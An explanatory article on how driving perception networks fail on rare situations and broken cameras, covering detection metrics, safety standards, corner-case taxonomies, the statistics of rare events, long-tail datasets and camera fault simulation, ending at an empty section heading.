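# How driving perception networks fail on rare situations and broken sensors, and how their robustness is assessed

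## What does a driving perception network do, and what counts as a failure?

A driving perception network turns data from a vehicle's sensors into a description of nearby objects, lanes and free space, which the rest of the driving software uses to plan the vehicle's movements. It is a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered model that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking rely on these networks. The networks work best on the kind of driving that makes up most of their training recordings. A cracked lens, a dead camera or an object that no recording contains can lead to a wrong description. Robustness researchers measure how often this happens and how it affects the vehicle.

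### From the lens to the planner

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into five parts: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP). The lens directs light onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of receivers. Each receiver builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that hits it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The receivers register only brightness, so the Bayer filter, a mosaic of colour filters, covers them. In every block of two by two receivers, two sit behind green filters, one behind red and one behind blue. Each pixel in the sensor's raw file therefore holds only one of three colour values. The ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). It also reduces noise, sharpens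 the picture, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result.

The finished image is an array of numbers. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore that researchers still use to test perception networks. Each of its camera images measures 1600 by 900 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 4.3 million numbers in total. The network passes these numbers through its layers and outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. In the nuScenes detection task, each box also has a class such as car or pedestrian, a position, a size, a heading, a velocity and sometimes an attribute such as sitting or standing.

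Most self-driving vehicles carry more than one type of sensor. The nuScenes cars had six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The LiDAR turned 20 times a second and recorded up to 1.4 million points in that time, each accurate to about two centimetres, at ranges up to 70 metres. Cameras capture colour and edges well but give depth only indirectly. LiDAR locates surfaces precisely, but its points are sparse and hold less information about what an object is. Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors into one estimate of the scene. Many networks do this in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a shared top-down map into which they project features from every sensor. A BEV map can also combine the views of several cameras. BEVFormer uses it this way, and *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous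 Vehicles* (2026) applied that network to the six nuScenes cameras.

A tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into moving objects, fusion may add detections from other sensors, and a planner then chooses a path and a speed. Because these stages lie between the detector and any hazardous behaviour, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) treats test results for a LiDAR detector as findings about one element of the system.

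### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

Engineers train most perception networks by supervised learning. Human annotators mark the correct boxes in recorded frames. A loss function then measures the gap between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to shrink that gap. Over many repetitions this procedure lowers the average loss on the training data:

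average loss = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is a sensor input, yᵢ its annotation, f the network and L the loss function. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) contrast this average with how safety engineers calculate risk, which is exposure multiplied by severity. Standard loss functions give every example the same weight, so a rare situation with deadly consequences counts no more than an ordinary one unless developers raise its weight or add copies of it.

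A network can also score well on its training frames by memorising them, so developers hold some data back. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation (comparing versions of a network) and 150 for the final test. Each scene belongs entirely to one set. Annotated frames are only half a second apart, so splitting them at random would put near-copies in different sets.

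A test score predicts performance on the road only if the training frames, the test frames and the frames the vehicle will meet are all independent draws from the same fixed probability distribution. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Real driving datasets depart from this condition. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving and favoured busy intersections, construction sites, rare vehicles and jaywalkers, which added variety but did not produce a random sample of driving. The distribution can also change after training. Abrecht and colleagues mention ageing sensors, which change the pixels even when the road stays the same, and a cracked lens has a similar effect within a second. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift. A held-out test set offers little protection against it, because its frames come from the same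 cars and cities as the training frames and share the same gaps.

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. An ODD may restrict the road type, region, weather or time of day. Mountain roads, for instance, lie outside the ODD of a system built for motorways. But an ODD is described in words, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify it down to the level of pixels. A developer can include rain but cannot list every pattern that raindrops may form on a lens.

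### How detection scores work

Suppose a frame shows four pedestrians and the network outputs four pedestrian boxes, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The boxes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 each fit a different pedestrian. The box at 0.6 surrounds a litter bin, so it is a false detection. The fourth pedestrian has no box, so the network has also made a missed detection. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 3/4. Recall, the share of real objects that the network found, is also 3/4.

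Both figures depend on the minimum confidence developers require. Discarding every box below 0.7 removes the false detection of the litter bin and raises precision to 1, but it also removes the correct box at 0.4 and lowers recall to 1/2. With a lower threshold, the network misses fewer objects but makes more false detections. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* adds that a missed object can be the more hazardous error.

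Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. In the example, precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/2. Between 1/2 and 3/4 it is 3/4, under the common convention of using the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. Past 3/4 it counts as zero, because the network does not detect the missed pedestrian at any threshold. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

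The tester also needs a rule for when a box matches an object. nuScenes measures the distance between their centres on the ground and applies limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box centred 1.5 metres from a pedestrian's centre counts as a match at 2 and 4 metres, but at the two stricter limits it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian counts as missed. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule over the older one, which requires boxes to overlap, because a small position error can leave a thin object such as a bicycle with no overlap. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the four limits and the ten object classes.

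The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with five measures of how accurate the matched boxes are:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers the average errors in position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attribute. The formula caps each error at 1, so half of the score comes from mAP and half from the five accuracy terms.

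Two detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared show why the second half of NDS matters. PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had almost the same mAP, at 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS values were 45.3% and 38.4%. MonoDIS's velocity estimates were off by an average of 1.55 metres per second, which is above the cap, so it scored zero for that term. PointPillars was off by 0.32. MonoDIS also located objects less accurately, with an average error of 74 centimetres against 52 for PointPillars.

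The nearly equal mAP also hid large differences between classes. PointPillars had an AP of 68.4% for cars and 1.1% for bicycles, which return few laser points, while MonoDIS had 47.8% and 24.5%. A vehicle that relied on the LiDAR detector alone would miss almost every cyclist, and neither mAP nor NDS would show this. Neither score depends on where an object is relative to the vehicle's path, so missing a pedestrian directly ahead lowers them as much as missing one on the pavement behind.

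### Sensor fault, wrong output and dangerous act

The word "failure" can refer to a defect in a sensor, a wrong output from a network or a dangerous act by a vehicle. If a stone cracks a car's camera lens, the crack is a hardware fault. Ceccarelli and Secci observe that a camera with a broken lens still delivers images, but they contain an extra line or a more complicated pattern. The network processes these images like any others. It may output the same boxes as before, miss a pedestrian behind the crack, or draw a box around a pattern made by the broken glass. Whether the vehicle acts dangerously depends on the traffic, the other sensors and the planner.

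ISO 26262, one of two safety standards that cover different parts of this sequence, deals with malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), the standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Perception researchers often use "fault" more loosely. Possenti and colleagues, for example, also apply it to rain and fog.

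ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned in that sense. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from limits of a function that is working as designed. ISO (2022) describes the path to danger as a chain of cause and effect:

triggering condition → functional insufficiency → output insufficiency → possible hazardous behaviour

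A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system, either a gap in its specification or a limit of its technical performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that activates the weakness. The affected component then produces an output insufficiency, such as a missed or false detection, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the trigger is whatever circumstance made the sign look like a vehicle. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if someone can get hurt, for example because a car is following closely, and the situation is not brought under control.

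A cracked lens could be treated under either standard. Possenti and colleagues list it as a hardware fault, and ISO 21448 leaves such faults to ISO 26262. But ISO also names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of SOTIF hazards. An engineer can therefore treat the crack as the trigger and the network's inability to handle the altered image as the functional insufficiency. This stretches the standard somewhat, since Abrecht and colleagues apply the causal chain to systems that are otherwise free of faults, but the steps are the same.

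Each step can occur without the next, and a dangerous act can occur without a broken sensor or a wrong detection:

| Situation | Sensor fault | Wrong output | Dangerous act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crack crosses only the sky, and all boxes remain correct | Yes | No | No |
| The crack hides a pedestrian who is standing behind a barrier | Yes | Yes | No |
| The crack hides a pedestrian in the lane, no other sensor makes up for it, and the car drives on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
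| With an intact lens, the network confuses an unfamiliar stop sign with another sign that also requires stopping | No | Yes | No |
| With an intact lens, the car passes a parked van too fast to stop for a pedestrian hidden behind it | No | No | Yes |

Abrecht and colleagues use the confused stop sign to show that a wrong output can be harmless, since the vehicle still stops as it should. The hidden pedestrian is based on a case in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). No camera could have shown the person, so the detector made no mistake. The paper finds the weakness in the specification, which did not mention that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. It proposes representing such areas in the vehicle's model of its surroundings and defining how the vehicle should behave near them.

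A drop in AP on cracked-lens images is therefore evidence about the network's output, but it doesn't show how often the vehicle would have hit something. The failures considered here all arise without an attacker. Deliberate attacks on sensors or networks fall under cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### Corner cases

Engineers call an unusual input or situation a corner case if perception handles it poorly or training did not cover it. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts camera corner cases into five levels, ordered by how difficult they should be to detect. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to LiDAR and radar. It also separates sensor defects from outside influences on the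 sensor, which in effect splits the original pixel level in two. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces the extended scheme, in which a broken lens belongs to the hardware level.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The sensor has a defect | A camera has dead pixels after a fall |
| Physical, or pixel | An outside influence disturbs the pixel values | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image |
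| Domain | The surroundings look different as a whole | A car from continental Europe drives in Great Britain |
| Object | An unfamiliar kind of object appears | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number | A tree lies across a street after a storm |
| Scenario | The difficulty develops over a sequence of images | A person steps into the road from behind a parked trailer |

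Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that these levels are based on examples that people find difficult and ignore what a particular network has learned from. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues count a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the BMW and Daimler systems then on sale for conditional automation (the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over) worked only in traffic jams.

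Their alternative starts from the training data. Let P be the distribution of inputs x and labels y in the training set. A new sample is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training set contains practically nothing like it. Schmidt and colleagues then distinguish the following types:

- In a covariate corner case the input looks unfamiliar but its content does not: P(x) ≈ 0 while P(y) > 0. Cars and pedestrians in fog are an example for a network that has learned only from clear weather.
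- In a semantic corner case the image as a whole looks ordinary, but part of it shows something that the training labels do not cover, so that P(y) ≈ 0. The bear belongs here.
- In an observability corner case the sensor data lack the necessary information, as with a child hidden behind parked cars. The system has to infer the danger from earlier frames or from general knowledge.

The pixel and domain levels become covariate cases, and the object level becomes semantic. How a scene-level case is classified depends on the network. A fallen tree acts like an unknown object for a network that has learned to expect trees only at the roadside, but is not a corner case for one that recognises trees anywhere. Many scenario-level cases are problems of observability or cautious driving that a better detector would not solve. The cracked lens satisfies the formula for a covariate case, because the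 objects in view stay the same while the image changes. It fits Schmidt and colleagues' description less well, because they describe covariate cases as changes to the whole image, and a crack may affect only a narrow strip.

Under this definition, whether an input is a corner case depends on the training set. Fog stops being a corner case once developers add enough foggy images, and the same event can be a corner case for one manufacturer's network and routine for another's. The label no longer implies danger or even a wrong output. Schmidt and colleagues tested the link between unfamiliarity and error by adding artificial fog of three densities to street images. Their method scored 68% at distinguishing the lightest fog from clear weather, where 50% is guessing, and 98.5% for the densest. Over the same range, the accuracy of one network that labels every pixel fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Errors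 increased with unfamiliarity, but three densities of one kind of weather are weak evidence for a general rule.

The definition also does not specify how close to zero a probability must be. No two photographs are identical pixel for pixel, so every new image is technically absent from the training set. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compare images by a network's averaged internal activations. They count an image as unfamiliar when its activations lie far from those of the training images. Whether an image is a corner case then depends partly on the network that supplies the activations.

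## Why do training sets miss rare but plausible situations?

Training sets miss rare situations mainly because developers record far too little driving to encounter each one by chance. When a recording does contain a rare situation, it has little influence on training because the loss is averaged over all examples. How developers collect and select recordings may also exclude some cases, particularly sensor faults.

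### Absence by chance

Suppose that a situation occurs in a share p of all driving samples and that a developer records n independent samples. Each sample lacks the situation with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation holds for small p, and np is the expected number of occurrences. If a camera fault arises once per 100,000 driving hours, the expected number in a training set of 1,000 hours is 0.01, so the chance that the set contains no example is e^(−0.01), or 99%. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the developer would have to record about 300,000 hours. The 1,000 scenes of nuScenes total less than six hours. Yet in a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day, the fault would arise ten times a day.

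In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the problem to studying a million American Powerball tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so there is a 99.7% chance that the sample contains no winning ticket for that prize. Severe crashes are like the grand prize because they are rare per mile and matter more than almost anything else in the data.

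Absence from the data is also weak evidence that a situation is very rare. If a situation never occurs in n samples, the highest frequency p compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this becomes p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 hours without the camera fault, the developer can conclude only that it arises less often than about once in 333 hours, even though the true rate in the example is 300 times lower.

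Both formulas assume independent samples, and video frames are far from independent. nuScenes has about 40 annotated frames per scene, or 40,000 in total. If they were independent, the absence of dirty lenses from all of them would limit the frequency of dirty lenses to about one frame in 13,000. But a lens that is dirty in one frame is almost always still dirty half a second later. If all 40 frames of a scene agree, the scenes are the real samples, and the limit is only one scene in 333. For partial correlation, statisticians calculate an effective sample size:

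n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same scene. With ρ = 0.5, the 40,000 frames carry about as much information as 1,950 independent ones. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers often record at the same locations several times, which adds correlation between scenes. For a manufacturing defect in a lens, the number of different cameras matters most, because thousands of scenes from one camera show only whether that camera has the defect.

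A training set can also lack common things if it was recorded in the wrong places or seasons. Koopman reports that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain, when people wear yellow coats, nor construction zones, where they wear yellow vests, so more hours of the same fair-weather driving would not have helped.

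### A heavy tail of surprises

Developers could fill such gaps one at a time if there were only a few. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cases to show why the number of gaps matters. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and the developer fixes every kind of surprise that appears in a billion test miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
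|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Expected occurrences of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that the test reveals | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Much longer, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

The test produces about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. Most are repeats if there are 100 kinds, but nearly all are new if there are 100,000. In the second case, the developer can make almost 1,000 fixes without noticeably improving safety.

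The case with 100,000 kinds illustrates a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme or unusual events falls more slowly than an exponential curve. Abrecht and colleagues warn that developers cannot neglect these rare events. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work when the tail is heavy. It recommends using observed driving to work out whole classes of unusual situations in advance.

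Many surprises are combinations of ordinary things. Koopman contrasts a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker who holds a stop sign on a movable pole. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs. But the car may pass the fixed sign once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it has to wait for the worker's sign to turn to "slow". Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations.

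Whether driving has a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman's slides put a question mark after the term. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a power law, which has a heavy tail, to the behaviour of human-driven and automated vehicles. The fit holds for rare safety-critical events as well as common driving, and simulations based on it give crash rates consistent with real statistics. This supports a heavy tail in how vehicles move, but the paper does not measure how often lenses crack or strange objects appear, so a heavy tail in sensor inputs remains a plausible assumption. Its practical effect also depends on how well a network generalises. If training on ten types of debris enables a network to detect most others, it does not need separate training on each of thousands of rare objects.

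### Average loss and risk

A network may still handle a rare situation badly after developers have recorded it, because training lowers the average loss and not the risk. Summed over kinds of situation, the two are:

average loss = Σ fₖ × ℓₖ

risk = Σ fₖ × eₖ × sₖ

For each kind of situation k, f is its frequency, ℓ is the network's average loss, e is the probability of an error, and s is the severity of the resulting harm.

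Suppose that one frame in 10,000 shows an animal on the road, and let the error rate stand in for the loss. The network makes an error in 2% of ordinary frames and in every animal frame. If further training cuts the error rate on animal frames from 100% to 10%, the overall error rate falls by 0.009 percentage points. Cutting the error rate on ordinary frames from 2% to 1.99% lowers the overall rate slightly more, by 0.01 points. But if an error on an animal frame does 1,000 times as much harm as one on an ordinary frame, the improvement on animal frames reduces risk about 900 times as much as the improvement on ordinary frames.

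Standard loss functions also do not account for how dangerous a mistake is. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. They also caution that extra data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others. Weighting or copying rare examples cannot help with a situation that has no recorded examples. If only a few exist, a large network may memorise them, bringing their loss close to zero without learning to recognise new cases.

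Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity makes learning noisier as well. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along a gradient, which it estimates by averaging the gradients of n samples. Liu and Feng consider problems in which ordinary samples contribute nothing to this average in the long run, so that all the useful information comes from a small share ρ of critical samples. The ordinary samples still add random variation to each estimate. If the squared size of a sample's gradient is also unrelated to whether the sample is critical, then

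variance with all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with ordinary contributions set to zero

If one sample in a million is critical, the ordinary samples raise the variance at least a millionfold. Variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, so the algorithm would need at least a million times as many samples to reach the same precision.

These assumptions fit perception only loosely. A detector learns a lot from ordinary frames about what cars and pedestrians look like, so the average contribution of those frames is not zero, at least early in training. But that is when Liu and Feng consider the assumption about gradient sizes most plausible. The millionfold penalty is therefore better read as a limiting case than as an estimate for a real detector.

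Liu and Feng's point about imbalance applies more directly to perception. They write that most research on unbalanced training data deals with single images and ratios of around 100 to 1, whereas safety-critical driving scenarios may involve ratios of a million to 1. One remedy they propose is to train only on the critical events, but developers first have to find those events. Crash recordings alone are not enough, because a system learning to avoid crashes also needs near misses in which the vehicle reacted correctly.

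### The test set has the same gaps

In 2020, Willers and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch listed nine "safety concerns", meaning underlying causes of weaknesses in a DNN. One was that the data may approximate the real world poorly, for instance because they over-represent some conditions or omit small differences in how cameras are mounted. Another was that a network's behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown.

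Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen concerns. They divided the concern about data into four: an ODD that nobody can specify completely, insufficient coverage of that ODD, biases in the data, and mismatches between development data and the data in use, such as those caused by a different camera. They kept the concern about rare situations and placed it under analysis and evaluation, since rare cases may be missing from test data. They hold that some gap between data and ODD will always remain, and that developers have to show that the unknown cases add sufficiently little risk. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of AI safety methods, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) likewise hold that no realistic amount of training data can capture every situation.

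The held-out test set has the same gaps and is usually smaller than the training set. If the developer in the earlier example sets aside 150 of the 1,000 hours for testing, there is a 99.85% chance that those 150 hours contain no camera fault. A network that fails every time this fault occurs could still get a perfect score.

Willers and colleagues point out that adding faulty images to the test set by hand can violate the i.i.d. assumption behind the test score. Suppose a network makes errors on 2% of ordinary images and 50% of cracked-lens images, and one image in 10,000 on the road comes from a cracked lens. Its error rate on the road is then about 2.005%. If the tester adds enough cracked-lens images to make up a tenth of the test set, the measured rate rises to 6.8%, which matches neither the error rate in ordinary driving nor the rate with a cracked lens.

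The tester could report the two error rates separately and weight them by how often each condition occurs. But the frequency of a rare fault is usually unknown, and if the recordings contain no example of it, the rule of three gives only an upper limit. Abrecht and colleagues support separate test sets for particular conditions and accept that these need not follow the natural distribution. Such a set can show how well a network performs with cracked lenses, but not how often cracked lenses will occur in use.

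Choosing what to put in a separate set is difficult too. People select rare cases by what the scene means to them, for example because it shows a person in an unusual costume, while a network responds to patterns of pixels. Willers and colleagues conclude that developers can hardly identify in advance which situations are rare and critical for the network. A network may easily handle a scene that looks bizarre to a person but struggle with an ordinary scene because of an unlucky pattern of light.

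### Long-tail datasets

Since 2025, several groups have published datasets of the long tail, the many situations that are individually rare but not rare as a group. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotaxi company Waymo. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger one based on driving logs from Motional, another self-driving company. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents the KITScenes LongTail dataset.

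| Dataset | Contents | Method of selection | Closest category to a sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds from eight cameras | Rules and an AI model search driving logs, then people check the results | None; poor visibility appears among the criteria for pedestrian scenes |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds with camera and LiDAR data | An AI model scores clips for difficulty, then experts check the high scorers | Limited visibility, which includes spray on sensors |
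| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds from six cameras | Researchers adjust their routes and filter for rare events | Adverse weather |

Searches for rare situations select very little of ordinary driving. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, Xu and colleagues' automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, about 0.03% of the total. The resulting dataset includes animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, flooded roads and emergency vehicles.

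What counts as rare depends on the dataset. Wagner and colleagues define much of their long tail by comparison with nuScenes. They count night driving as long-tail data because about 88% of nuScenes scenes take place by day, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h because speeds in nuScenes reach only about 60 km/h. Both situations are common on German roads. In nuReasoning, 81.3% of clips are in the lowest qualifying difficulty range, where the car has to slow down, yield or make a similar adjustment but faces no immediate conflict. Only 0.4%, about 80 clips, are in the highest range, which covers imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards.

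None of the three datasets has a category for dead cameras, cracked lenses or other hardware faults. The datasets are meant mainly to test decisions. All three score the path a system plans, and nuReasoning also scores answers to questions about the scene. Wagner and colleagues justify this focus by arguing that decision-making in rare situations, not perception, has long held back automated driving. They point to the spread of self-driving cars to new regions and to perception that generalises better than before. This evidence concerns working sensors in new surroundings and does not show how perception performs when a sensor is damaged.

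Automatic measures of rarity are also biased towards events on the road. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores the rarity of images using text descriptions of about 200,000 driving scenes. Each element in a description gets a higher score the fewer images contain it, and an image's score is the sum of these, corrected for the number of elements. This score can single out an image with an unusual animal, but a crack in the lens would raise it only if the description mentioned the crack.

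Another approach is to generate more training data. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), relying on carefully selected recordings from several synchronised cameras limits how far developers can extend training to rare events. Its method turns single-camera videos, which are much easier to find, into training data for vehicles with several cameras. Systems trained on these data handled rare events significantly better in a driving simulator.

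### Faults that collection may filter out

Recordings may contain even fewer sensor faults than chance alone would produce, because technicians maintain the recording vehicles, developers may discard logs with missing or corrupted images, and annotators can label little in a black image. The evidence for this explanation is indirect.

Huang and colleagues come closest to documenting a filter that could remove recordings with broken sensors. They started from "engineering-prefiltered" driving logs but did not specify what the prefilter removed. When the decisive moment lay near the edge of a clip, they also required enough synchronised sensor data in the adjacent log. Either step could eliminate recordings with a dead camera. The search rules used by Xu and colleagues could also miss such recordings, because they rely on labels from automatic perception. If a damaged camera prevented the software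 from detecting a cyclist, a rule that looks for cyclists could overlook the scene. Both papers' effects on recordings with broken sensors are inferred here from their methods.

nuReasoning includes a clip only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. An unusual object alone is not enough. This criterion probably selects against silent faults. If a crack hid a pedestrian and the car drove on without incident, the clip would probably score too low for inclusion, even though it would be valuable for studying missed detections.

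Labelling difficulty is a weaker explanation when the vehicle also carries LiDAR. Huang and colleagues obtained their 3D boxes from LiDAR point clouds, and the same method could label the objects in front of a dead camera. But they excluded annotations that remained ambiguous after review. In a dataset without LiDAR, a black image may leave annotators nothing to mark.

The effect of maintenance on training data is also inferred, though it is plausible. Willers and colleagues recommend that developers plan data collection around predictable changes such as sensor ageing, which a fleet of new, well-kept cars would hardly show.

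If such filtering occurs, larger datasets will not fully compensate for it. Suppose that maintenance makes a camera fault ten times rarer in the recording fleet than in customers' cars, and that developers discard nine out of ten affected logs. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours in customers' cars then appears in the data once per 10 million hours. A million hours of unfiltered recordings from customers' cars would contain about ten examples, but a million hours of filtered data would have a 90% chance of containing none. If developers discard every affected log, more driving will not add any examples, so they have to keep faulty recordings on purpose or create the faults themselves.

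## What breaks in a camera, and what does the network do with the faulty image?

A camera fault either stops the image or alters it. The effect of an altered image on the perception network depends on the type of fault and its strength. In one set of tests, 500 dead pixels lowered a detector's average precision by about four points, while coloured fringes from an uncorrected lens brought another detector's close to zero. Recordings contain so few images from broken cameras that researchers usually simulate the faults, and some of the largest effects may come from the simulation rather than the fault.

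### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product can fail before it does. Engineers divide the product into parts and list each part's failure modes, the ways it can fail. They then identify each mode's causes and effects, rank the modes by risk and address the worst. Condensation is one failure mode of a vehicle camera, and a sharp fall in the outside temperature can cause it. Moisture on the lens leaves halos in the image, but moisture inside the camera body can stop the camera from working.

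Ceccarelli and Secci applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the five parts of a front camera, checked their list against the literature, and ended up with 26 failure modes. They didn't rank the failures by risk because they had no reference data for credible ratings. They measured how faulty images affect perception networks, but not how likely each fault is.

| Part | Faults that alter the image | Faults that can stop the image |
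|---|---|---|
| Lens | Cracks, dirt, raindrops, condensation, ice, sand, salt corrosion, heat, flare, poor focus, wrong brightness | Water |
| Camera body | Electrical overload, heat, sand, wind | Electrical overload, heat, water, condensation, ice, salt corrosion |
| Bayer filter | A filter that does not work, which gives wrong colours | None listed |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, dust spots, banding, bright lines | None listed |
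| ISP | Missing or incomplete demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening, or correction of lens distortion or colour fringes | An ISP that does not respond |

Fourteen of the 26 failure modes can affect the lens. A defective shutter or diaphragm lets in too much or too little light. Flare occurs when sunlight reflects inside the lens and leaves coloured spots along a line. Chromatic aberration occurs because the lens bends each colour by a different amount, which leaves mostly purple fringes on the edges of objects unless the image signal processor (ISP) removes them. On the image sensor, dust casts small round shadows, and banding covers the picture with parallel stripes. Laser light from a LiDAR can also damage the sensor and leave bright lines, though this is now very rare.

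Other software can easily detect when an image is missing or completely black or white. A scratched lens or a failed noise filter gives no such clear signal. Ceccarelli and Secci found existing countermeasures for almost every individual fault, such as lens heaters against ice and circuits that correct dead pixels, but no coordinated approach to all of them.

Some faults leave the picture undamaged. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released in 2026 has 41 routines for camera faults, including one in which the camera's driver software crashes and the last good frame repeats. In another, frames arrive between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds late. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.8 seconds would make the network place a parked car about 11 metres too far ahead, even if the box it drew fitted the car in the image perfectly. Vibration can also shift a camera in its mounting. The picture stays sharp, but the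 vehicle's software converts positions in the image into the wrong positions on the road.

### Simulating the faults

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote a software library that adds faults to finished images. It uses a few basic techniques:

- Overlays imitate cracks, dirt, rain, ice, condensation and banding. The program superimposes a picture of, for example, a scratched lens on the camera image. For a partly transparent overlay, the usual formula is: new value = α × overlay + (1 − α) × original, where α is the opacity. With α = 0.5, a scratch of brightness 200 turns a pixel of brightness 100 into one of 150.
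- Blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. The squares range from 1 by 1 pixel, which changes nothing, to 25 by 25.
- A brightness factor makes the image darker or lighter. A factor of 0 gives a black image, 1 the original and 15 an almost white one.
- For dead pixels, the program sets 1, 50, 200 or 500 randomly chosen pixels to black. It can also draw whole black lines.
- Random noise, reduced sharpness and added colour fringes imitate missing ISP steps. The test images had already passed through an ISP, so the researchers could not simply switch a step off.

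The library produced 130 configurations of 15 faults. Dirt accounts for 36 configurations, blur for 25 and broken lenses for 16, but these numbers do not reflect how common the faults are. Ceccarelli and Secci left out faults that produce no image and faults such as heat damage that have no single typical effect. They also left out bright lines and wind damage, which they considered very rare, and uncorrected lens distortion, because the test images did not come from wide-angle cameras.

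### Six detectors on KITTI images

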